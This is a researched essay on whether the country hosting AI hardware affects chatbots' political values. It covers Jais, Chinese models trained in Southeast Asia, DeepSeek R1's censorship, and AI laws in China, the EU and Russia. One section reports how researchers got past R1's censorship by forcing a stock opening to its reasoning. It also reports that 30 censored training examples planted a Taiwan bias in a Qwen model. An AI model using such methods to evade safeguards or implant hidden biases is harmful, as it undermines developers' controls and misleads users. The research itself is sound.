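Many of these studies make a model choose from a short list of answers, which is not how people normally use one. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, raised this objection to political-orientation tests and added that the tests have biases of their own. In Barmettler's second experiment, which also supports the critics, eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the government's short summary of each. The models had agreed most with left-wing parties on the Smartvote questionnaire, but on the referendums most were closest to centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote. Grok voted no 45 times out of 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, so these votes do not show it to be left-wing or right-wing.

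The language of the question can matter just as much. The model from Mistral, a French company, answered yes to 17% of the referendums in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a study by Walker and Timoneda that found GPT more conservative in the languages of conservative societies.

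Small technical choices can also reverse a result. In Bladon and Bent's study, the researchers first looked for the letter A or B, but two of the Chinese models tended to start their answers with a new line or a bracket, so they appeared not to choose between countries. After the researchers allowed for this, Yi's small shift in China's favour became a small shift against it.

Researchers disagree more about how much a prompt's wording affects the results. Barmettler's review of earlier research cites Röttger and colleagues, who found that a model's results on the Political Compass, a popular online test, change when the prompt does. It also cites later work by Sakhawat and colleagues, in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%. If that holds generally, saying that one model is to the left of another on the same test is safer than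 calling either left-wing.

Finally, Chang and colleagues, Chupilkin and Pourdavood all questioned models through the companies' own services, where hidden instructions or filters may affect the answers, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out. Bladon and Bent avoided this problem by running models on their own machine, which limited them to small ones.

### Four causes that usually come together

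Suppose Baidu's model writes a cold description of a Hong Kong dissident. Baidu is a Chinese company, and its model probably learned from a lot of Chinese text and was probably trained in China. The model is also subject to Chinese law, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Any of these four factors could explain the description. An American model typically differs from Baidu's in all four, so comparing the two cannot show which factor matters. Testing more models of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because no statistical method can separate the effects of causes that always occur together. None of the studies described here compared models by where they were trained.

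The studies can still narrow down the causes a little. When one model gives different answers in Chinese and English, its developer and weights are the same, so the difference must come from the language of the question. Gemini and Grok both come from American companies and answered in English, yet their answers differed sharply, so the companies' own decisions probably explain much of that difference.

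Qwen had no measurable preference for China after pretraining, which takes up most of the computing. The preference appeared in post-training. This suggests that the location of the hardware didn't cause it, assuming that Alibaba ran both stages in the same country. Alibaba's staff may have selected pro-China examples because they agreed with them, because customers expected it or because a regulator required it, and the test cannot distinguish between these reasons.

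To separate the effect of the hardware's location from other causes, researchers need a model whose developer and data centre are in different countries. If the location mattered, an Emirati company's model trained in California should give more Californian answers than a version trained in Abu Dhabi. Both versions would have to start from the same model.

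## When the hardware and the developer are in different countries

An Emirati company trained its Arabic chatbot in California, two Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia, and people all over the world run Chinese models on their own machines. Where researchers have tested such models, the answers reflect the developer's choices and the training text. Nobody has reported any influence from the values of the country where the hardware is located.

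### An Arabic model trained in Santa Clara

Jais comes from the same partners in Abu Dhabi and California as Sherkala. The first version, released in 2023, has 13 billion weights. Writing as Inception's chief executive, Jackson (2023) said in *Jais* that pretraining took about 22 days on sixteen machines of the supercomputer Condor Galaxy 1. Cerebras announced that Condor Galaxy 1 was in a commercial data centre in Santa Clara, California. Jackson nonetheless presented Jais as a way to build "sovereign AI capability in the UAE", and its system prompt described the model as made in the Emirates.

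The model's refusals are a good place to look for any effect of Californian hosting on its values. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the developers' technical paper, explains where those refusals came from. The team trained the chatbot to avoid five kinds of harm identified in earlier research: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, dangerous errors in fields such as medicine, help with crime, and emotional manipulation of users who forget they are talking to a machine. Most of the training examples came from DoNotAnswer, a public set of about 6,000 risky questions with harmless replies, which the team translated from English into Arabic. They added about 1,000 examples on religion and politics from Arabic websites, partly to teach the chatbot to avoid certain sensitive discussions. In the system prompt, they also told it to refuse to write verses from the Quran, presumably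 because it might misquote them.

An American would recognise most of these rules, but the developers took them from published research that they could have downloaded anywhere. The same is true of the training text. *Jais and Jais-chat* reports that 59% of it was English, 29% Arabic and 12% computer code. The English part included American court opinions and the emails of Enron, the bankrupt Texan energy company. A quarter of the original Arabic collection was machine-translated from English Wikipedia and English books. Jais therefore learned from a great deal of American writing, and would have learned the same from it if it had been trained in Abu Dhabi.

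As the host country, the United States had a say in who could use Condor Galaxy 1. Cerebras said it operated the machine under American law to keep advanced AI out of the hands of "adversary states". This power does not extend to how an approved customer's chatbot answers questions about abortion. It also belongs to the federal government, so the people of Santa Clara, where the machine is, had no more part in it than other Americans.

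The norms of the Arab world are more visible in the second generation. *Jais 2* (2026) describes models that the partners trained on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, both in California, except for a last stage on other machines. The team used a language model to write about 116,000 safety questions and answers, about 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as repression, labour migration and government megaprojects. The questions were often accusatory, and the team told the language model how to answer each type. Answers on territorial disputes had to "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims", and those on social inequality had to mention government programmes where relevant.

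The team then used an existing Arabic safety test in which another model, GPT-5, judged the answers. For regional disputes, one question was whether the answer confirmed the country's narrative and affirmed its sovereign rights. GPT-5 marked answers from both a government's perspective and an opposition's. The larger Jais 2 model gave safe answers 88.7% of the time from the government's perspective, against 72.6% for a Llama model of the same size. From the opposition's perspective, the two were less than two points apart. Jais 2's answers thus suit governments better than Llama's do, but this may have little to do with its Arab makers, since one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 97.4% on the same government measure. The first question for regional disputes also accepts a refusal, so a model can score well partly by declining to answer.

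The system prompt the team tested for Jais 2 differs between languages. The Arabic version requires complete neutrality on politics and culture, with short, general answers that mention no parties or points of view. The English version has no such rule. An Egyptian who asks about an election in Arabic may therefore get a vaguer answer than she would in English, even from the same weights on the same machine.

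In Buyl and colleagues' study of political figures, a Jais model was at the conservative nationalist extreme. Few people would have predicted this from the politics of Santa Clara, where the hardware was. As with Sherkala, the Californians who affected the model were the Cerebras staff who helped develop it.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The Irish Times carried the report as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The companies wanted Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow them to buy for use in China. They typically leased space in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated, and Chinese demand had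 helped to produce a data centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia. The leasing was legal because the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have prevented it.

According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, ByteDance was later working on a larger project with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to install the chips for research and development. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the $2.5 billion plan would have made its business many times larger.

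None of these reports mentions a request from Singapore or Malaysia for a say in how the models behave. This is only weak evidence that neither country asked, because the leases are private and the journalists were writing about chips. But both governments probably had little bargaining power. A lease between ByteDance and Aolani does not need a minister's signature. If one country made awkward demands about chatbots, the tenant could look for space in another, and Beijing would welcome its return to China. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Beijing was forcing AI companies to use domestic chips.

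The Southeast Asian governments that Yang and Li studied won concessions from Alibaba's cloud business, but Alibaba wanted customers in those countries. A company that only wants to train a model needs electricity and chips for a few months, and can then take the weights elsewhere. ByteDance could train a model in Malaysia, then run it for users on Chinese-made chips in China. The Malaysian government could still regulate a chatbot offered to Malaysians, but it could do that even if ByteDance had trained the model in Shanghai.

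The American and Chinese governments clearly influenced these arrangements, though neither country hosted the overseas hardware. American export controls led the companies to train their models abroad. Chinese rules barred them from moving private data out of the country, so they had to do any custom training on a Chinese client's own records in China.

Comparing Alibaba with DeepSeek, which was training its models in China according to the Financial Times, might suggest whether the hardware's location has an effect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports a test of four Chinese models. A researcher asked each model the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, and counted the answers in which Chinese official positions displaced the subject. For example, when asked how Australia views the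 international order, Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, began with Australia but moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, in English, such displacement occurred in 35% of DeepSeek's answers and about 14% of those from Alibaba's Qwen.

The rest of the results make it hard to attribute Qwen's lower figure to Singapore. On questions about Taiwan itself, Qwen was the worst of the four, with 97.5% of its answers failing. When the researcher asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, its answer began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The press reports also do not identify which models Alibaba trained abroad. Alibaba and DeepSeek differ in their staff, data and customers as well as their data centres.

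### Chinese weights on other people's machines

With open weights, the arrangement is reversed. The developer trains the model at home, and people in other countries run it wherever they like. If a model's outlook came from the country where it ran, DeepSeek's R1 should stop expressing Chinese views when it runs on a laptop in Boston or a server in Frankfurt.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still censors some subjects when it runs on hardware outside China. They wanted to separate ordinary safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, from what they call local censorship, which is particular to one model or developer. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and related material. They gathered questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o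 write more. After discarding any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, they put the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

On these questions, R1 usually skipped its written reasoning and produced a stock passage favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

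The researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, so the collection cannot show how common censorship is. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories, and two-thirds of the questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. These high rates apply to subjects the researchers chose because Chinese censors cared about them.

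The researchers also put the original 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It censored 13.4% of them. Microsoft's hosting may not explain why this rate is lower than R1's, since V3 is a different model. But the result shows that renting DeepSeek's weights from an American company is not enough to remove the Chinese positions.

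Another experiment shows how little training such a habit requires. Naseh and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities, trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples meant to improve its reasoning, plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The researchers had reproduced Beijing's line on Taiwan through the training data alone, without any instruction from Beijing.

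The censorship is also fragile. When the researchers made R1 begin its reasoning with the stock phrase "Okay, the user is asking", repeating it where necessary, R1 fully answered 97.9% of the censored questions. Other developers have retrained Chinese models to remove the censorship. It can also disappear in distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1, and these censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions.

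A newer case supports the same conclusion. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the San Francisco company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the CTGT model's answer was that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions but did not establish why the censorship did not carry over. Perhaps the training examples contained little about Chinese politics. The Taiwan experiment suggests that a few dozen examples on that subject would have made a difference.

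### The language of the question

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that in its tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic also noted that the weights were running locally, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused these results.

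That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model from Moonshot. Its answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

The Commerce Department has a stake in how American models compare. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". But CEIAS, which has no commercial interest in American models, also found a large effect of language. On its ten most sensitive topics, the four Chinese models drifted into official Chinese positions in 24% of their English answers and 59% of their Mandarin ones. From English to Mandarin, the rate rose from 41% to 83% for Kimi and from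 8% to 62% for GLM-5, made by the company Zhipu. Qwen was the exception, with about the same rate in both languages.

These differences matter to anyone who expects a host country's people to benefit from having the hardware nearby. Many Malaysians and Singaporeans speak Mandarin. If one of them asks Kimi about human rights in Mandarin, they will probably get more of Beijing's opinions than an Estonian who asks in English, even if both questions go to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

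Refusals may depend less on language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares requests that merely express a political view with requests that could help people act together, as in a protest. Chinese models refused the second kind more often, by 27.1 percentage points in English and 29.2 in Chinese. Among requests with little potential for collective action, they still refused 42% of those directed against a government. These results may differ from CAISI's because they measure different things, since a model can refuse to help with a protest in every language and still repeat the Party's account of Taiwan's history mainly in Chinese.

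It is harder to say whether newer models are better or worse. Just Security, an American online journal, says CAISI has found that alignment with the Party is deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's published evaluations offer little support for this. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud machines but reported only its abilities and cost. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covered only cyberattacks. In the 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released roughly five months earlier.

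### Filters that depend on the route

Some Chinese censorship disappears when the user reaches the model through another service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a test in which models answered questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own service refused 20 of the questions put to Kimi K2.6. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political. When the researchers sent the same requests through an intermediary called NanoGPT, Kimi answered all 20.

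The model itself could evidently answer, so the refusals most likely came from a filter on Moonshot's service. The Nintendo questions support this, because a crude filter is more likely than a capable model to misclassify questions about a video game company as politically sensitive.

Filters and training can also work together. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models agree to write political claims of the kind that influence campaigns use. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often when the claims were critical of China than when they were harmless. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests (27.5%) before the model could respond, so the blocks can explain at most 27.5 points of the gap. The rest seems to come from the model itself, and would probably remain if someone ran it without the filter.

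Intermediaries complicate such tests. CEIAS reached its four models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various suppliers, which may add system prompts or run modified versions. Its figures describe what an OpenRouter customer would get, which might differ from what someone who downloaded the weights would see. The evidence is clearest for R1 because Naseh and colleagues examined the weights that DeepSeek distributes for private use.

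### The comparison nobody has made

| Case | Developer | Where the hardware is | Whose norms appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | Inception and its university partner in Abu Dhabi, with Cerebras in California | Trained in Santa Clara, California | Those of English-language safety research, with additions for Arab religion and politics |
| Jais 2 | The same | Trained mostly in California | As above, with more respect for governments' official claims |
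| Alibaba and ByteDance models trained abroad | Chinese companies | Southeast Asia | Unknown, since the reports do not identify the models |
| DeepSeek R1, downloaded | A Chinese company | Wherever the user runs it | The Chinese government's, unless someone retrains the model or works around the censorship |
| Kimi K2.6 on the questions Moonshot refused | A Chinese company | Not stated for either route | Chinese political censorship through Moonshot's service, but not through NanoGPT |

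No study has varied only the location of the hardware. Groeneveld and colleagues came close by training models in two locations, but they didn't ask the models questions about values. Nobody trained a second Jais in Abu Dhabi to compare with the one trained in Santa Clara. Location could therefore have a small effect, although every influence that can be traced in these cases came from a person's choice of data, instructions or filters.

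The missing experiment would be easy to do for inference. A researcher could run Kimi's open weights in Malaysia and in Germany, with the same settings and no filter, and ask both copies about Taiwan. For training, the experiment would require paying for the same run more than once. Alibaba and ByteDance are well placed to try it because they have access to machines both in China and abroad, but they have no obvious commercial reason to.

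## What the law attaches to the place of storage, training or use

A law could make a data centre's location affect a model's answers, even if the location has no effect of its own. A government might, for instance, require every model running on its territory to respect the national religion. Laws about data and AI apply to particular activities, such as storing records in a country, training a model there, offering a service to its residents or selling to its government. A company can escape some of these laws by moving its machines, but the laws that affect a model's values mostly apply wherever the machines are.

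### Storing users' data at home

A data localization law requires companies to store or process certain data inside a country. Russia's law, in force since September 2015, requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to keep it in databases on Russian territory. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store their full payment records only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border transaction. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical systems, such as power grids and banks, to store the personal and other important data they collect in mainland China there. They must pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

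Governments want local storage mainly because it puts records within reach of their own police and courts, and sometimes out of reach of foreign ones. It doesn't change the model. If India extended its local storage rule to chatbots, and a woman in Mumbai asked one whether her daughter should marry outside their caste, the service would have to save the exchange in Mumbai instead of Virginia. The same model would still answer the next person who asked.

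Her conversation could affect the weights later if the developer used it for training, as Bhatia and colleagues did with real users' conversations. But a localization law may make this less likely. If her records can't leave India and the developer trains its models in Texas, the records stay out of the training data. A strict law could therefore leave a country's citizens with less influence over a model than people in countries without one. It could also make them more cautious about what they ask, since a government that can read the records might punish them for it, but this wouldn't change how the model answers a given question.

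AI companies sell local storage as a product feature. OpenAI calls it data residency, and began offering it to business customers in Europe in February 2025 and in Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea that May. Customers can have their conversations and uploaded files stored in a region they choose. When OpenAI extended the offer to more countries in November 2025, it promised ChatGPT's business customers local storage, but inference could still take place elsewhere. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on these customers' data. A bank in Seoul that pays for Korean storage gets the same model, with the same refusals, as a bank in Madrid.

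### China's rules follow the service

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, do regulate a model's values. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism or damages the country's image. It also includes more familiar prohibitions on discrimination and obscenity.

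Article 2 applies these rules to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, which the draft of that April did not. The Measures therefore apply to any model Alibaba offers to the public in mainland China, whether it trained the model in Shanghai or Malaysia. They would not apply to a model it offered only to Brazilians, although other Chinese laws would still bind Alibaba as a company in China. Having servers abroad does not exempt a foreign service. Under Article 20, the internet regulator can have other agencies act against a service from outside the mainland that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

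The Measures also affect training, because a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it. A technical standard of February 2024, which regulators have used when approving services, set a test for the required values. The provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions that it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of another list, which included questions about China's political system and culture. This limit prevented a developer from passing by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

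The exemption in Article 2 has not led Chinese companies to routinely make uncensored models for foreigners. Naseh and colleagues found that the downloadable weights of DeepSeek's R1 still reproduce Beijing's position on Taiwan. DeepSeek also serves the Chinese public, so it has to make a model that satisfies the regulator, and it may see little reason to pay for a second one. If so, Chinese law shapes the answers of a model running on a laptop in Boston, even though the Measures do not apply there.

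### European rules follow the market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. It also covers some AI systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. Training a model in the EU does not by itself trigger most of the Act's duties, because the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A firm that trained a model in Finland and sold it only in Asia would therefore avoid most of the rules.

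Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

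The Act does not prescribe a model's opinions. Its answers can favour more immigration or less without EU approval. But a duty to reduce risks does affect which requests a model refuses, such as those for help making a pathogen. The developer largely decides what the model should refuse, subject to the Commission's review. The Act is thus closer to universal limits than to the Chinese approach, although its limits bind only companies that want European customers.

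European residents have an indirect say in these rules, because they elect the Parliament that voted for the Act. People who live beside a data centre in Finland have no more say than people in Portugal.

### Russia's law joins storage to values

Russia's AI law of July 2026 combines a location requirement with a test of a model's values. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had already said that ChatGPT and GigaChat, the chatbot of the state-owned bank Sberbank, had "a different understanding of good and evil". Anna Varfolomeeva, who quotes him in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values"* (2026), traces this concern about models' values to the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012, which persuaded the Kremlin that Western values could bring down the regime. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin said that models had to learn Russian values, or they would suggest foreign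 ones to millions of people, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026).

The first draft, which the Ministry of Digital Development published on 18 March 2026, was much stricter than the final law. It would have allowed the authorities to ban or restrict "cross-border" AI, Andrew Osborn of Reuters reported. Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer, told the state news agency RIA that the term covered any foreign model that sends users' data to its developer abroad, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. RIA also reported that a model with more than 500,000 daily users would have to keep Russian users' information in Russia for three years.

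Dyakov thought that Russian organisations could still safely run Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen on their own machines, because the data would stay there. On this reading, the draft would have favoured Qwen over Claude because of where users' data went, regardless of the opinions either model expressed, so a rule about data flows is a clumsy way to keep out foreign values.

The draft also included a category of "trusted" models for the public sector and critical infrastructure. Bodies including the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, would have inspected them, according to www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026). Large companies and business associations criticised the draft, and a presidential council on civil law objected that parts of it undermined copyright. In June, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government was not considering bans on foreign models,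 as Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026) reported.

The final text left out the ban, the trusted category and the rules on liability for harm, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that later regulations would deal with cross-border models. The ban could therefore return in another form. The reference to traditional values stayed in, although it too had drawn questions, as Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* noted. The lower house passed the law on 8 July. Putin signed it, and the government published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

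### Sovereign and national models

The law covers general-purpose models with at least one billion weights. It creates two kinds of approved model, sovereign and national, and developers can choose whether to apply for either status.

A sovereign model must be Russian throughout. A Russian developer must determine its characteristics at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and, according to Denuo, the initial coefficients (presumably the random weights from which training starts). A national model may contain foreign components, even an entire foreign model, if their licences are open and a Russian developer determines the essential characteristics. That allowance matters because almost all major Russian models build on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

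For both kinds, the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half of the votes in the developer, as the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains. Denuo points out that a foreign partner could therefore hold a minority share.

Both kinds of model must also process users' requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. This is stricter than the older rule on personal data, under which the owner's nationality is irrelevant (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). A developer that keeps its databases in a foreign-owned data centre in Moscow could comply with the personal data law and still not qualify for either status.

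It is less clear whether a sovereign model must be trained in Russia. Grigorenko's office said such a model must be fully developed there, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026). The law firms, however, say the data centre requirement covers requests and stored data, and the rules on development concern who does the work and whether the developer can repeat it. If the firms are right, Sberbank could in principle train a model on rented machines abroad, bring the weights to Russia and apply for sovereign status, though sanctions would make that hard.

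### The values test

To qualify, a model also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". These values are listed in Presidential Decree 809 of November 2022 and include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, collectivism and historical memory. Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, reported in August that officials did not plan to write a separate list for AI. The main unsolved problem was how a laboratory could measure notions such as justice and historical memory.

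On 30 November the television channel TV Rain (Дождь) found the ministry's draft rules for the test on a government website. According to its report, *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models at the state's expense. A developer would have to disclose its model's architecture and size, confirm that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model through its API. The institute would put test questions to the model and assess the answers against reference data, partly using other AI models as judges. It would update and publish the questions no more than once a year.

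Officials had discussed a more elaborate scheme in August. Under the version Antipov described, several accredited laboratories would also try to trick models into breaking their restrictions, and the ministry would make the final decision. Since the November rules are still a draft, the procedure could change again. The ministry wants the rules to take effect on 1 March 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether the test changes what Russian chatbots say.

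The decree's values are vague enough that the people who write the reference answers will have a good deal of power. Two Russians could both value historical memory and still disagree about Stalin. *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (Аргументы Недели, 2026) reported that in August Yandex, the Russian search company, presented the government with a plan for a national set of questions and reference answers. The FSB wanted to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Industry representatives replied that companies release new versions every few weeks and that a blind test of each one would slow them down badly. One proposed compromise was to publish a set of practice questions and keep the final test secret, with questions on the same subjects but worded differently.

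The industry also wanted a joint commission of officials, companies and expert organisations to write the test. The ministry has since prepared its November package of rules with industry representatives, according to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). None of these reports describes a role for ordinary Russians. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* records a four-week public consultation on the March draft, but the objections that Denuo and Meduza describe came from companies, business associations and the presidential council. So far the Russian government has gained a way to influence models' values that the Russian population does not have.

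### Location or certification

If OpenAI ran ChatGPT in a Russian-owned data centre in Moscow, it would meet the location requirement without changing the model's weights. The institute could also question a model running in Kazakhstan and judge its answers just as well. The certification is therefore the part of the law that affects values, and the location requirement is a separate condition for the same rewards.

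Antipov says those rewards include preferential treatment in state procurement and access to data from government information systems, and that schools and public services are likely to be the first to use the approved models. Developers whose models pass the values test may also train them on publicly available copyrighted works without infringing copyright, an exception that Denuo describes as limited to sovereign and national models. The law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) lists taking part in drafting ethical rules for AI among the law's support measures, so these developers may also gain a say in the rules.

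The law does not ban other models, and a developer that wants none of these advantages can ignore the test. The pressure to meet it could grow after 1 March 2027, when the government gains the power to name cases in which organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Information systems that already contain another model by that date have until 1 September 2032 to comply if they process and store their data in Russia. Location matters for this limited purpose, because it gives a foreign model several more years of use. The law firms disagree about when the two categories take effect. Pepeliaev Group gives 1 March 2027, while Thotahewage and Tarasenko say the law's main provisions take effect on 1 September 2026 and only the government's powers and the labelling rules take effect in March 2027.

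Local machines might also make the certification easier to enforce, since inspectors could check on site that the model in use is the version that passed. But the ownership requirement already puts the developer under Russian control, so the courts could punish the developer even if the machines were abroad.

Passing the test may not require new weights either. The institute would judge answers received through the programming interface, after any filtering, and the scheme discussed in August would require applicants to describe their filters. A company could take an open Chinese model, make modest changes and block answers an examiner would dislike. Attempts to trick the model, if they remain part of the procedure, would make this riskier, but Russia could still end up certifying the service built around a model more than the values in the model itself.

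The United States has used its purchasing power in a similar way, but without any location requirement. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The condition applies only to developers that sell to the government, wherever they train their models.

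### Where the copying took place

Copyright is unusual because the place of training can decide a case. Training involves copying works, and copyright law is national, so the law of the country where the copying happened generally applies.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court in 2023, alleging that Stability had used millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It kept a narrower claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy, the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a limited point about trade marks, since early versions of the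 model had sometimes reproduced its watermark. The following month the judge allowed Getty to appeal her ruling on the infringing copy.

Stability had its headquarters in London but trained its model on machines outside Britain, which ended the main claim. If it had trained the model there, the court would have had to decide whether the copying was lawful. A host country can therefore affect what goes into a model by permitting or forbidding copying on its territory. Japan, for example, has had a broad copyright exception for data analysis since 2019, which gives developers a reason to train there.

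Copyright law probably has little effect on a model's values. A strict law could keep a country's newspapers out of the training text, and the model might then reflect that country's debates less well. But the law would exclude liberal and conservative newspapers alike, and a developer could avoid it by training somewhere else. The European Union has tried to prevent this. According to the preamble to the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

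### A host that would set its own law aside

Saudi Arabia has proposed something close to the opposite of localization. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published in April 2025 for a month of public comment, would let companies as well as governments use data embassies. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that keeps data under another country's legal protection, much as a diplomatic mission does for its papers. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backups of important government records there on these terms.

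The draft describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would use a data centre in Saudi Arabia under its own law. In an extended hub, a separate operator would run the data centre, again under the foreign country's law. A virtual hub would let a provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state. If Germany were approved, a German company could keep its files in Riyadh and German law would govern access to them.

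The Saudi government was offering to give up part of its courts' power over machines in the country, which is the usual basis for believing that hosting brings control. It made the offer to attract customers, which suggests that it did not expect them to come on ordinary terms. The draft concerns the data that customers store, so Saudi Arabia could presumably still regulate a chatbot offered to Saudis. But it would have less authority over a foreign model running in one of these hubs than over the same model in an ordinary Saudi data centre, and in exchange Saudi residents would gain only whatever the building brought to the local economy.

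| Law | What triggers it | Does the machines' location matter? | Does it reach a model's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's personal data law | Collecting Russian citizens' personal data | Yes, databases must be in Russia | No |
| India's payment data rule | Operating a payment system in India | Yes, records must be in India | No |
| China's Cybersecurity Law (storage rule) | Collecting important data in China as an operator of critical systems | Yes, data must be on the mainland | No |
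| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | No | Yes, directly |
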